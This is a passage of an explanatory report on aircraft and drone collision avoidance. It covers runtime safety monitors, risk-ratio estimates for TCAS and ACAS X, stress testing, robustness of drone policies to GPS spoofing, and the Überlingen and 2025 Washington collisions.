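Braking at 130 m stops the drones 55 m apart. They then hover facing each other, because the monitor guarantees separation but not progress.

### The ASTM standard

The aviation version of Simplex is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269. It adds an "input manager", which checks data before the monitor uses them. It also distinguishes the limit the aircraft must never cross from the earlier threshold at which the monitor acts. For the drones, the limit is 50 m and the threshold depends on the braking distance.

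F3269 allows several monitors and fallbacks on one aircraft, and defines their coverage as

(all states that some monitor covers) ∩ (all states that some fallback covers).

The aircraft may use the system only in conditions that both the monitor and a fallback can handle. If the monitor can detect trouble in strong wind but no fallback can handle that wind, the drone has to stay out of it.

The monitor and fallback need the same level of assurance that the policy would have needed without them, according to *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and other members of the standard's working group. The benefit is that these parts are simpler and change less often. ASTM also warns designers not to use a monitor to make up for a poor policy.

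### Adjusting an action instead of replacing it

A switch to full braking is abrupt, and an aircraft near the threshold may switch back and forth between controllers. A barrier filter avoids both problems by changing the proposed action as little as possible. It uses the barrier condition described earlier for groups of aircraft, which makes them approach each other more slowly as they near the limit.

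With α = 0.1 per second, as before, the condition allows a closing speed of 30 m/s at 350 m, so the filter does nothing. At 320 m it allows 27 m/s. If the drones share that limit equally, each filter slows its drone from 15 m/s to 13.5 m/s. The filter acts earlier than the braking monitor but more gently. Hobbs and colleagues note that filters generally need more computing power than a switch.

This simple condition ignores the limits of the brakes. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, include them by limiting the closing speed at distance *d* to

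√(4*a*(*d* − *R*)),

where *R* is the required separation. At 125 m this gives 30 m/s, which matches the braking calculation.

### Monitors built from proofs

A proof about a model covers a real drone only while the drone and its surroundings behave as the model allows. ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer (2016), turns a verified model into an arithmetic test that software can run during flight. The test checks whether the model permits the change between successive sensor readings.

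The proof in the example assumes that neither drone exceeds 15 m/s, so the distance should fall by at most 30 m each second. If one reading is 160 m and the next is 120 m, either B is faster than assumed or a sensor is wrong. The test detects the failed assumption but can't correct it, and A may already be too close to stop.

In *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues used proofs about climbs and descents to build a complete monitor and fallback for ACAS X. They call a state "safeable" if a safe plan will still be available at the next check, and "critical" if the safe plan has to start now. In the example, the state is safeable at 160 m and critical at 130 m. The fallback waits until the state is critical, then starts one of seven plans.

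The test covered about 12,000 simulated encounters in which a 2016 version of ACAS X tended to give bad advice. When sensor noise stayed within the proofs' assumptions, the fallback prevented all near mid-air collisions (NMACs). With more noise than the proofs allowed for, about 90% of encounters ended in an NMAC under ACAS X alone, compared with about 45% when the fallback could adjust ACAS X's scores. The fallback did even better without ACAS X.

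In 500,000 more typical encounters, the fallback reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision only from 1.69 to 1.63 per 10,000, a difference that could be due to chance. These proofs also assume that neither aircraft turns.

### Choosing from a menu of verified manoeuvres

Designers can let a policy choose only from manoeuvres that verified software has already approved, instead of checking what the policy proposes. NASA researchers tried this in 2020 with DAIDALUS, the software that calculates ranges of safe headings, speeds, heights and climb rates. In *A Learning-Based Guidance Selection Mechanism for a Formally Verified Sense and Avoid*, Balachandran, Bajaj and colleagues trained a small neural network to choose which of the four to change, and DAIDALUS then supplied the manoeuvre.

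The network learned sensible maneuvers in simulated encounters with one intruder. When the drone and the intruder were on course to pass very close, the network usually changed the drone's speed, which kept it on its route. If the intruder came nearly head-on, a change of speed wouldn't help, so the network changed the drone's height instead. The simulations were preliminary, and the researchers reported no collision rates.

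Any single choice from the menu avoids conflict as long as the intruder holds its course. A series of choices isn't guaranteed to work, though, because the network might keep switching between options. Balachandran and colleagues warn that such a selection method may fail to settle on one.

*ICAROUS*, by Consiglio, Muñoz and colleagues, describes a design for the NASA drone software of the same name. Verified software finds the safe manoeuvres, an unverified optimiser picks one, and verified software checks the result. If the optimiser never reaches an answer, a safe but less efficient manoeuvre is still available.

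### The ICAROUS flight tests

NASA tested ICAROUS on a real eight-rotor drone, as Consiglio, Duffy and colleagues (2019) report in *Sense and Avoid Characterization of the Independent Configurable Architecture for Reliable Operations*. The drone flew at 10 m/s and received the intruding aircraft's position by ADS-B. ICAROUS could change only the drone's heading and had to keep the drone at least 1,000 or 2,000 ft (305 or 610 m) from the intruder, depending on the test.

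| Intruder | Closing speed when head-on | Runs | Losses of separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-wing drone | 30 m/s | 16 | 0 |
| Crewed light aircraft | about 60 m/s | 26 | 16 |

Sixteen successes are encouraging, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence.

Consiglio and colleagues attribute 15 of the 16 losses to the test site and the chosen settings. The drone had to stay within its operators' sight, so some encounters began too late, and in a few the aircraft had already lost separation. At 10 m/s, the drone needs about 30 s to move 1,000 ft sideways, and the light aircraft flies about 1.6 km in that time, so even verified software can't keep them apart if the fallback starts too late.

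In the remaining case, the drone unexpectedly slowed to 0.53 m/s. At 21 s before the closest approach, ICAROUS could find no suitable turn. It found safe changes of speed and height, but its decision software couldn't use them yet. It found a turn 16 s before the closest approach, but this was too late, and the aircraft passed 231 m apart. The 2020 network could choose among all these options.

The intruders in these tests never reacted to the drone, so the results don't show what happens when both aircraft have monitors.

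### When the other drone has a monitor too

A's monitor accepted "hold speed" at 160 m because it assumed that B would brake when A did. If B behaves differently after A starts braking at 130 m, the result can be much worse:

| What B does | Result |
|---|---|
| Brakes at 3 m/s² immediately | They stop 55 m apart |
| Brakes at 3 m/s² half a second late | They stop 47.5 m apart |
| Brakes at 1.5 m/s² | They stop 17.5 m apart |
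| Holds its speed | B hits A after about 6 s |

A's designer could avoid relying on B by making the fallback a sideways move. At 1.5 m/s, the speed used in the first example, A needs 33 s to open a gap of 50 m, so the monitor has to act at about 1,000 m.

B's designer may do the same. The two fallbacks can then clash, as the manoeuvres did in the first example, even though each is proved to work against an aircraft that holds its course. Because the drones have the same limits, both monitors act at about the same time, and neither can detect the other's manoeuvre before selecting its own. By the time they detect the clash, less than 33 s remain, and neither drone has a proved manoeuvre left.

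F3269 doesn't solve this problem. It covers several monitoring systems only if they don't compete to control the same output. Two drones meet that condition, because each controls only its own motors, but their manoeuvres can still clash. Even for a single aircraft, Nagarajan and colleagues leave the question of how to choose between several monitors and fallbacks to further research.

Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues came closer to a solution by giving every vehicle in a group its own monitor and fallback. They split each pair's barrier condition in two, so each vehicle can satisfy its half without knowing what the other will do. They proved that this keeps the whole group safe.

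They also simulated a flock of 15 vehicles for 50 s. Vehicles repeatedly came too close to each other during the first 40 s without the monitors, but none did with them. The fallbacks were active only 2.47% of the time on average. But the proof assumes all vehicles are identical and use the same fallback and switching rule. The researchers left mixed groups and tests on real vehicles to future work.

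### Contracts between monitors

Designers of different vehicles could instead state what each monitor assumes and guarantees. If component 1 is safe whenever condition *p* holds, and component 2 always ensures *p*, then component 1 is safe when the two work together. Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning.

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) applies the Simplex architecture to two components of a ground rover. When the battery runs low, the mission planner's fallback sends the rover back to the last charging station. This is safe only if the return trip uses no more energy than the trip out. The navigation component's fallback guarantees that, but its normal controller doesn't, so both components must switch to their fallbacks together. Phan and colleagues proved that the rover never runs out of power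 under this rule.

For the two drones, the contract could be "brake at 3 m/s² or more before the braking distance runs out". The two companies would have to agree on the braking rate, the timing and how to measure distance, but they could keep their learned policies secret and update them freely. Phan and colleagues proved their result for parts of one vehicle, which one team can design together. Rival companies would also need some way to check that each keeps to the contract.

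### Needless interventions

A safe monitor can still be useless if it interferes too often. Auto GCAS's designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. One pilot said a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off, and they would lose its protection.

The designers therefore used test dives in a 1995 study to measure when pilots would pull up on their own. They chose a limit of 1.5 s, so an intervention doesn't count as a nuisance if waiting another 1.5 s would have been too late. By that measure, A's braking at 130 m isn't a nuisance, because the drones reach the 125 m limit less than 0.2 s later.

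Planning for a less cooperative intruder makes needless interventions more common. Suppose A's policy would slow down safely by itself at 400 m. A monitor that relies on B to brake never intervenes, but one that assumes B will hold its course takes over at about 1,000 m every time.

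## How is the remaining collision risk measured?

Engineers estimate how often aircraft will collide despite proofs and monitors, mostly by simulating millions of encounters. Some risk remains because the assumptions behind these safeguards can fail. Sensors can be wrong, wind can push a drone off course, a pilot can respond late, and two aircraft can meet in a way that no designer considered. There are also encounters in which no maneuver can prevent a collision.

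### Target levels and risk ratios

A target level of safety is the highest accident rate that regulators will accept, usually stated per flight hour. ICAO's planners use one to decide how far apart to place routes and flight levels. For en-route airspace, the target is typically five fatal accidents per billion flight hours in each dimension, so vertical and sideways errors have separate allowances.

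A collision avoidance system can't meet such a target by itself, because its designers don't control how often aircraft get close. Regulators therefore usually set a limit on its risk ratio:

risk ratio = chance of an NMAC per encounter with the system / chance without it.

A ratio of 0 means the system prevents every near mid-air collision (NMAC), and a ratio above 1 means it causes more than it prevents. ICAO's limits on the ratio for airliners assume that the ownship's pilot obeys the advisory. The limit is 0.18 if the intruder has no collision avoidance system, 0.32 if it has one but its pilot ignores the advisory, and 0.04 if both pilots obey.

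The 2020 edition of ASTM's detect-and-avoid standard set risk ratio limits for small drones that meet crewed aircraft: 0.18 if the crewed aircraft broadcasts its position and 0.30 if it doesn't. ASTM plans to refine its risk ratios, according to its *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements*.

### From radar data to simulated encounters

Most US estimates rely on encounter models from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, used one to compare two versions of TCAS II. The method has five steps:

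1. **Collect encounters.** The laboratory used nine months of US radar data, covering 24 million flight hours, and found 393,077 encounters.
2. **Fit a model.** One network of probabilities describes how encounters begin, and another describes how each aircraft's turns, climbs and speed then change. The networks preserve links between these quantities. For example, aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster.
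3. **Sample new encounters.** Espindle and colleagues generated 500,000, each about a minute long.
4. **Simulate each encounter with and without TCAS.** They used a manufacturer's TCAS code. The simulated pilots either waited five seconds and then followed the advisory, or ignored it.
5. **Calculate the risk ratio.** They compared the weighted number of NMACs with and without TCAS.

Only about 0.3% of encounters lead to an NMAC even without TCAS. With TCAS on both aircraft, 500,000 ordinary samples would have produced about 25 NMACs, too few to tell the two versions apart. Espindle and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, which draws dangerous encounters more often and gives each one less weight.

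In 95% of the samples, the aircraft were due to pass within 500 ft horizontally, and in 47.5%, within 100 ft vertically. About 45% were therefore heading for an NMAC. On average, each of these encounters counts as 0.003 / 0.45, or about 1/150, of an ordinary one. The simulation includes about 225,000 of them instead of 1,500, but their weighted total is still about 1,500.

### Results for TCAS II

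The table compares TCAS II version 7.1 under the US model with an earlier study of nearly the same version under a European model:

| Encounter | ICAO's limit | US model | European model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pilots respond | 4% | 1.59% | 2.0% |
| The intruder's pilot ignores TCAS | 32% | 9.61% | 20.2% |
| The intruder has no TCAS | 18% | 12.29% | 22.1% |

ICAO's limits apply to its own test encounters, so the 22.1% doesn't mean that TCAS exceeds them. But in two of the three cases, almost the same software has about twice the risk ratio under the European model.

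Espindle and colleagues attribute this partly to aircraft flying level more often in the US model (60–75% of aircraft in encounters, compared with 35–55% in the European one). TCAS has more trouble tracking an intruder that suddenly climbs or descends. Level flight can't be the whole explanation, because with the older version of TCAS, the US risk ratio for unequipped intruders that were not flying level was 16.1%, still well below the European figure.

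A risk ratio therefore describes a system in a particular airspace. NRC Canada's *Transport Canada Airborne Detect and Avoid Flight Trials 2022/2023* (2024) likewise concludes that engineers need a new assessment each time they fit a sensor to a different drone or use it in different traffic.

The ratio also combines NMACs that TCAS failed to prevent with NMACs that happened only because a pilot followed a TCAS instruction. In the US model, TCAS caused about a fifth of the remaining NMACs when both pilots responded, and nearly half when one pilot ignored it.

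To compare a risk ratio with a target level of safety, engineers also need to know how often aircraft meet:

NMACs per flight hour = encounters per flight hour × chance of an NMAC without the system × risk ratio.

For the US model with both pilots responding, the rate is 0.0163 × 0.0031 × 0.0159 ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁷ NMACs per flight hour, or one every 1.2 million hours. Encounters were about seven times rarer in the European data, so the same risk ratio would leave far fewer NMACs there.

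Katz and colleagues put the chance that an NMAC is an actual collision at less than one in ten. The US estimate therefore implies at most one collision in about 12 million flight hours. The actual rates are about one in 650 million flight hours for passenger and cargo jets worldwide, and about one in 4 million for US general aviation, which includes private flying. The model includes both kinds of traffic, so its estimate is a poor guide to the risk for either.

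### ACAS Xa and real pilots

ACAS Xa, the airliner version of ACAS X, does better than TCAS II in most simulations. *Adaptive Stress Testing* reports that in about 6 million encounters from the Lincoln Laboratory model, the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) was 1.74 per 10,000 with ACAS Xa and 2.18 with TCAS II, a reduction of 20%. In two other sets of encounters, the reductions were 17% and 54%. ACAS Xa also issued about half as many alerts.

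Pilots affect the remaining collision risk more than the choice of system does. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023), a study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, cites radar data from around 20 large US airports in which pilots followed only 62% of advisories to climb or descend.

Safety studies usually allow for this by averaging two cases, one where both pilots respond and one where a single pilot doesn't. With the US figures for TCAS II, the result is

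0.62 × 1.59% + 0.38 × 9.61% ≈ 4.6%.

This leaves out encounters where neither pilot responds. If each pilot independently responds 62% of the time, both ignore TCAS in about 14% of encounters, and the system then has no effect. Including those cases gives

0.38 × 1.59% + 0.47 × 9.61% + 0.14 × 100% ≈ 19%.

The second figure is probably too high, because pilots often ignore an advisory when they can already see the other aircraft. Still, an estimate can depend heavily on a convenient assumption about how people behave. A drone that responds to advisories automatically would avoid this particular problem.

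Engineers also often simplify altimeter errors by simulating an encounter with perfect altimeters, then adding a random error to the final vertical gap. This misses cases where a small error changes the advisory itself. The Dutch study simulated one pair of flight paths repeatedly with different small sensor errors and only one pilot responding. The aircraft passed 1,380 ft apart vertically in one run and 53 ft apart in another.

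Simulating the altimeter errors throughout the encounter raised the estimated probability of an NMAC by up to 8% for TCAS II and up to 63% for ACAS Xa. In *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, Stroeve suggests that ACAS Xa's developers may have made it less robust by tuning it in simulations that did not do this. Regulators who then test a system with the same simulator may miss the weakness.

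### Encounters between unlike systems

Most published figures are for two aircraft with the same system. Espindle and colleagues paired an old version of TCAS II with a new one and found a risk ratio of 1.60%, between the 1.61% for two old versions and the 1.59% for two new ones. This is reassuring for upgrades, but it may not apply to less similar systems, because the two versions share most of their logic and use the same coordination messages.

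Londner (2015) studied a harder combination, in which a drone received only instructions to turn while the other aircraft used TCAS or ACAS Xa to climb or descend. The drone could still change height for other reasons and disrupt the other aircraft's manoeuvre. ACAS Xa handled this better than TCAS, and coordinating the vertical movements reduced the risk. The later Dutch study left out pairs in which one aircraft had TCAS II and the other had ACAS Xa.

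A collision avoidance system can have a good risk ratio and still keep a drone from making progress. Stroeve simulated a drone following ACAS Xu, the version for large drones, while an unequipped aircraft approached at the same speed on a path 45° from the drone's. The drone kept turning away and back without getting past. The two stayed at least 1.4 km apart, so the encounter would be a success if judged only by NMACs.

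### Searching for the likeliest failure

Random simulation can miss rare failures, so engineers also look for them deliberately. Drumm (1996) describes a problem with an early version of TCAS that arose when one aircraft was climbing, the other was descending, and their pilots planned to level off 1,000 ft apart. Neither TCAS had information about the planned level-offs, so each predicted that the other aircraft would keep climbing or descending and issued an instruction to cross the other's altitude. Engineers varied the encounter in simulation and found cases where both pilots followed the instructions and the aircraft still passed within 100 ft vertically. The FAA required new software by the end of 1994.

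Adaptive stress testing automates this search. A learning algorithm controls the uncertain parts of a simulation, such as how the pilots fly when they have no advisory, and tries to cause an NMAC. Its reward has three parts:

- a large bonus if an NMAC occurs;
- a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft if it doesn't;
- the logarithm of the probability of each event along the way.

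The last part penalizes unlikely events. An event with a probability of 1 in 10 gets a penalty of 2.3, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 gets 6.9. The algorithm therefore searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a collision. It returns to promising sequences to try variations.

The researchers tested prototypes of ACAS Xa without access to the source code, so the method would also work on rival companies' software supplied only as compiled programs.

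In 100 two-aircraft encounters, the search found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in 18. Ordinary random simulation found none with the same computing time. In several cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilots responded, so an aircraft that was above the intruder when told to climb was below it by the time the climb began.

The search found NMACs in 25 of 100 encounters with three aircraft. Some were caused by the messages that coordinate each pair. Suppose A and B agree that A will pass above B, B and C agree that B will pass above C, and C and A agree that C will pass above A. Each agreement is sensible, but no arrangement satisfies all three. Each aircraft receives one message not to climb and another not to descend, so all three keep the same vertical speed and converge. ACAS X's developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

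The researchers also searched for encounters where one system failed and the other didn't. From 2,700 starting points, they found 28 encounters that ended in an NMAC with ACAS Xa but not with TCAS II, and 39 where the reverse happened. In some of the 28, ACAS Xa had waited longer before alerting, which is also how it avoids unnecessary alerts.

These counts are not failure rates, because the algorithm was trying to cause collisions. If a search finds nothing, a failure may still exist.

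### How much testing would be enough?

Flight tests can show whether a simulator is realistic, but they can't measure how often very rare events happen. ACAS Xa's developers flew 279 scripted encounters in two major tests, according to Katz and colleagues, and used the results mainly to improve the system and its simulations.

Suppose collisions happen at random at a rate of λ per flight hour. The chance of having none in *n* hours is *e*^(−λ*n*). This falls to 5% when λ*n* = ln 20 ≈ 3, so after *n* hours without a collision, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about

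3 / *n*.

To show that the collision rate is below one in 10 million flight hours, a fleet would need to fly about 30 million hours without a collision. A thousand drones flying eight hours a day would take about ten years to fly that many. Any major software update during that time would weaken the evidence, because the earlier hours would have been flown with a different system.

Mixed fleets need more tests because more kinds of encounter are possible. Ten designs can form 55 kinds of pair, of which 45 (10 × 9 / 2) combine different designs and 10 combine two aircraft of the same design. If three aircraft can meet at once, there are 220 kinds of three-aircraft group.

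An average over the whole fleet can hide a serious clash. Suppose the ten designs are equally common and meet at random. Each pair of different designs then accounts for 2% of meetings. If one such pair gets no protection at all and every other pair has a risk ratio of 1.6%, the average is

0.98 × 1.6% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 3.6%.

This is still below ICAO's 4% limit for two equipped aircraft, so regulators would need a separate figure for each pair to find the problem.

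Simulating 500,000 encounters for each of the 55 pairs would take 27.5 million runs, fewer than the 75 million in one ACAS X study. The harder part is getting working copies of all ten systems into one simulator and repeating ten of the 55 tests whenever one company updates its software.

### When new aircraft change the traffic

The main objection to these methods is that encounter models describe past traffic. Stroeve points out that ACAS Xu's developers used models of crewed aircraft because they had too little radar data on drones. Drones fly lower, can hover, and interact with service providers, according to the public repository Airspace Encounter Models.

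Drones may also meet for different reasons. If UTM separates most flights before take-off, more of the remaining encounters will involve a drone that has left its planned route. A model that simulates only isolated pairs of drones also can't represent the domino effect, in which one evasive manoeuvre causes the next conflict. A system could therefore do well on millions of simulated encounters that have little in common with the real ones it will face.

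*Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) uses a set of encounters designed for hovering aircraft. Wu (2021) tested ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters and air taxis, by adding simulated cargo drones to recorded air traffic, which produced about 7 million encounters. This method can test routes that nobody flies yet. But the pilots in the recordings flew without any drones around them, so researchers can't tell from this data how they would have reacted.

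Engineers can also correct their models once a system is in service. TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a report whenever they issue an advisory, and researchers collect these reports to look for problems. Between 2001 and 2005, European monitoring found that pilots often responded to the TCAS instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with the opposite of the intended maneuver. Some climbed faster when they should have slowed their climb. Version 7.1 of TCAS replaced the instruction with "Level off, level off".

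## What happens when the data are false or a party does not comply?

A collision avoidance system can work as designed and still not prevent a collision. In 2002, two airliners collided over Germany even though their systems had chosen compatible manoeuvres, because one crew obeyed an air traffic controller instead of its system. Protection can also fail when position data are false, when an aircraft lacks the right equipment, or when it broadcasts nothing.

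### False positions

Most small drones get their position from GPS and broadcast it to others. Near tall buildings, reflected signals can cause errors of 10 to 60 m in that position. An attacker can also "spoof" a drone by transmitting fake GPS signals, which has worked 5–40% of the time in field tests. A drone may then have false data about both its own position and its neighbours'. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained to keep drones apart despite such errors.

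The study models this as a game against an adversary. At each step, a drone receives false data with probability *R*. The adversary can shift each reported position by up to 60 m both east or west and north or south, and can also change speeds by 2 m/s and headings by 5°. A reported position can therefore be wrong by up to about 85 m, and the distance between two drones by up to about 170 m. The study counts any approach within 100 m as a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

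Finding the most damaging false data normally takes a search at every training step. Zongo and colleagues replace the search with a formula. A neural network estimates the value *V* of each situation, meaning the total future reward that the policy can expect from there. For small errors, *V* changes almost linearly, so the adversary lowers it most by pushing every number to its limit in whichever direction reduces *V*:

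false data = *S* − κ × sign(∇*V*(*S*)).

Here *S* is the true data, κ is the largest error allowed in each number, and ∇*V* is how fast *V* changes with each number. Suppose *V* rises by 0.002 for each metre the intruder is further east, falls by 0.001 for each metre it is further north, and rises by 0.01 for each m/s of its speed. The adversary reports the intruder 60 m too far west, 60 m too far north and 2 m/s too slow. This lowers *V* by 0.12 + 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.20.

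The researchers proved that if *V* is smooth, the error in this shortcut is at most proportional to the square of the permitted errors. But the formula finds the data that make a situation look as bad as possible. An attacker who wanted a collision might instead make a nearby drone look far away.

### How much performance can false data cost?

Zongo and colleagues first trained an ordinary policy on correct data, then trained a second version with the adversary. They penalised the second version for acting differently on true and false data, and for departing from the original policy when the data were correct. Without the second penalty, training became unstable and the policy had many near mid-air collisions (NMACs) even with perfect data.

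They also proved a limit on the expected loss of reward:

loss ≤ [γ*R* / (1 − γ)] × *Q* × √(2*B*).

*Q* is the largest possible size of the expected reward, γ is the discount applied to later rewards, and *B* measures how much false data change the policy's choice of action. The limit is proportional to *R*, so doubling the share of false data doubles the limit.

In practice, the limit is loose. The study used γ = 0.99, so with *R* = 0.35 the first factor is about 35. Two expected rewards can never differ by more than 2*Q* anyway, so the formula adds information only if *B* is below about 0.0017, which would mean that false data change the policy's action probabilities by no more than about 3 percentage points on average. The paper doesn't report *B*, and the formula limits only lost reward, not collisions.

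The simulations are more informative. Drones flew two routes of about 10 km that crossed and later merged, and could change only their speed. The researchers ran 100 episodes at each level of corruption:

| Share of data corrupted | NMACs per episode, ordinary policy | NMACs per episode, robust policy |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 25% | Near zero | Near zero |
| 35% | Rising steeply | Near zero |
| 95% | About 18 | About 5 |

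The robust policy clearly did better, but the ordinary one already tolerated 25% corruption. The researchers did not compare the robust policy with policies made robust in other ways, such as by adding random errors during training.

The test is also easier than a real attack because the adversary corrupted each reading independently. With 35% corruption, five readings in a row are all false only about once in 190 tries. A real spoofer can take over a drone's GPS receiver and gradually shift the reported position, so that every reading is false but plausible. Zongo and colleagues expect their policy's advantage to shrink as attacks become more persistent.

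Every drone in the study also ran the same policy, so the results don't cover a rival company's drone that reacts differently to false data.

### Überlingen: the controller and TCAS disagree

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were both flying at 36,000 ft near Überlingen, in southern Germany. They were on crossing paths, and the controller in Zurich noticed too late. The timeline comes from BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official report by Germany's air accident investigators:

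| Time before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 s | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 s | The controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly | |
| 36 s | TCAS instructs "climb" as the pilot starts to descend | TCAS instructs "descend" |
| 34 s | | The pilot starts to descend |
| 33 s | The copilot points out the TCAS instruction, and the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
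| 29 s | The controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 22 s | | TCAS instructs "increase descent" |
| 13 s | | The crew reports a TCAS descent to the controller |
| 8 s | TCAS instructs "increase climb" | |

The aircraft collided at 34,890 ft, killing all 71 people on board.

The two TCAS units had correctly coordinated their advisories, one to climb and the other to descend. If the Tupolev had stayed level, the Boeing would have passed roughly 700 ft below it at its initial descent rate. Doing the opposite of the advisory was therefore much more dangerous than ignoring it. The TCAS II risk estimates by Espindle and colleagues accounted for pilots who ignored advisories, but not for pilots who did the opposite.

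The controller also told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was to their left. No one reported a TCAS advisory to the controller until 13 s before the collision.

The BFU gave two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev crew descended against the TCAS advisory. It also blamed the instructions from ICAO, national authorities, airlines and the manufacturer, which were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". The Swiss air navigation company had also for years tolerated having only one controller work during quiet periods at night while the other rested.

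### Which instruction pilots follow now

US pilots were already following TCAS over the controller when the two conflicted, and ICAO now takes the same position, according to *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* on Code7700, a pilot's website. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a later accident, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), quotes one US airline's manual, which tells pilots to respond promptly to a TCAS advisory even if it conflicts with the controller's instructions, unless that would endanger the flight.

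Pilots don't always follow a rule, even when it is clear. In the US radar data described earlier, they followed only 62% of advisories. One likely reason is that pilots and controllers often consider TCAS's advisories unnecessary. According to the NTSB, this is because its logic doesn't allow for the smaller distances that are normal when pilots have agreed to keep apart by sight.

### Washington: a warning without an instruction

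On the night of 29 January 2025, an airliner approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with a US Army helicopter, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The NTSB found several causes, including a helicopter route too close to a runway approach and too much reliance on pilots seeing and avoiding one another. It listed the limits of the aircraft's alerting systems as a contributing factor.

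The airliner had TCAS II. The helicopter had no collision avoidance system, but its transponder replied to TCAS's signals, so TCAS could detect it. TCAS announced "Traffic, traffic" 19 s before the collision but gave no instruction to climb or descend, because it doesn't give those instructions below 900 ft during a descent. The announcement didn't indicate where to look, and the airline's manual told pilots not to manoeuvre on a traffic warning alone. The recorders indicate that the crew saw the helicopter only about one second before impact.

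Engineers chose the height limit when aircraft waiting on the ground could trigger false advisories in aircraft that were landing. Modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody lowered the limit. MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated this encounter with different equipment and settings, assuming that pilots began to obey an initial advisory after five seconds:

| Change | Reduction in the risk of an NMAC |
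|---|---|
| TCAS II gives advisories down to 300 ft | More than 65% |
| The airliner has ACAS Xa, giving advisories down to 300 ft | More than 90% |
| The helicopter has ACAS Xr (still in development), and the airliner's TCAS is unchanged | More than 50% |

ACAS Xa with its standard settings would not have issued an advisory, because it has the same height limits as TCAS II. These simulations cover one encounter, so they don't show how many unnecessary advisories a lower limit would cause elsewhere. The NTSB therefore recommended that the FAA evaluate lower limits before requiring them.

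### What broadcasting could have done

The helicopter had equipment to broadcast its position by ADS-B, but wrong settings prevented the broadcasts. The FAA had no ADS-B data from it for the previous two years. Correcting the settings would not have helped the airliner's crew, because the airliner could send ADS-B messages but not receive them.

A receiver could have helped even though the helicopter's broadcasts were off. US ground stations rebroadcast the positions of aircraft that radar can track, which included the helicopter. In the NTSB's simulation, a suitable receiver and display would have given the airliner's crew a spoken warning 59 s before the collision, with the helicopter's direction, relative height and distance. A second warning would have followed 35 s before the collision.

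Pilots need about 12.5 s to recognise an approaching aircraft, decide what to do and manoeuvre, according to guidance the NTSB cites. The actual warning therefore left about 6 s to find the helicopter in the dark against city lights, while the simulated one would have left about 46 s. Such displays help pilots look for other traffic but don't tell them how to avoid it, and no approved display was available for this type of airliner.

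The helicopter crew's tablets could have produced a warning 48 seconds before the collision. But their helmets couldn't play sound from the tablets, and other Army pilots said they didn't monitor the screens on these low routes because flying took too much attention.

According to GAO, Congress has since required military helicopters on training flights in certain airspace to warn nearby commercial aircraft in a way that is compatible with TCAS, unless they have a waiver. This requirement alone would probably not have prevented the collision, because the Army helicopter's transponder had already triggered a TCAS warning.

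### Aircraft that broadcast nothing

Some aircraft are even harder for a drone to detect. Gliders, balloons, crop dusters and some helicopters may have no ADS-B, and aircraft on sensitive government missions can switch it off. Many fly below 500 ft, where delivery drones fly. By December 2025, the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for drone flights beyond the operator's sight, and GAO found that most relied on receiving ADS-B.

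Suppose 20% of the aircraft that such a drone meets broadcast nothing, and the system reduces collision risk to 18% of its original level for the rest, the limit in ASTM's 2020 standard. The overall risk ratio is

0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.34.

More than half of the remaining risk comes from the aircraft that the drone can't detect. Perfecting the algorithm for the 80% it can detect would only lower the risk ratio to 0.20. Adding a sensor that meets ASTM's limit of 0.30 for aircraft that don't broadcast would lower it by about as much.

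General aviation groups told GAO that drones should therefore carry or use a second way to detect traffic. Each has drawbacks:

- **Cameras** have trouble telling aircraft from birds, and clouds can block their view.
- **Microphones** pick up wind and road noise.
- **Ground radar** works at night but can have a short range and is hard to move.

One drone company objected that extra equipment could make a collision more harmful, because a heavier drone does more damage.

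The alternative is to make more crewed aircraft broadcast. Some commenters on the FAA's proposed drone rule called this the only workable solution, according to Unmanned Airspace, and many wanted cheap portable devices. The FAA has had a standard for a simpler beacon for years, but no manufacturer has built such a beacon, partly because of the cost. Tests in 2024 found that the signal from portable ADS-B devices could weaken depending on where and how the pilot mounted them in the cockpit. Some pilots also object to being tracked.

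The FAA eventually wants all aircraft to share their positions electronically, using new technology for two-way communication between drones and other aircraft. GAO found that the agency had not decided who would do what, or by when. Its plan for detect-and-avoid technology runs to 2030 but sets no milestones after 2026. FAA officials said they had limited resources and had concentrated on waivers and the new drone rule. The Department of Transportation agreed with GAO's recommendation to set out specific actions, roles, costs and milestones.

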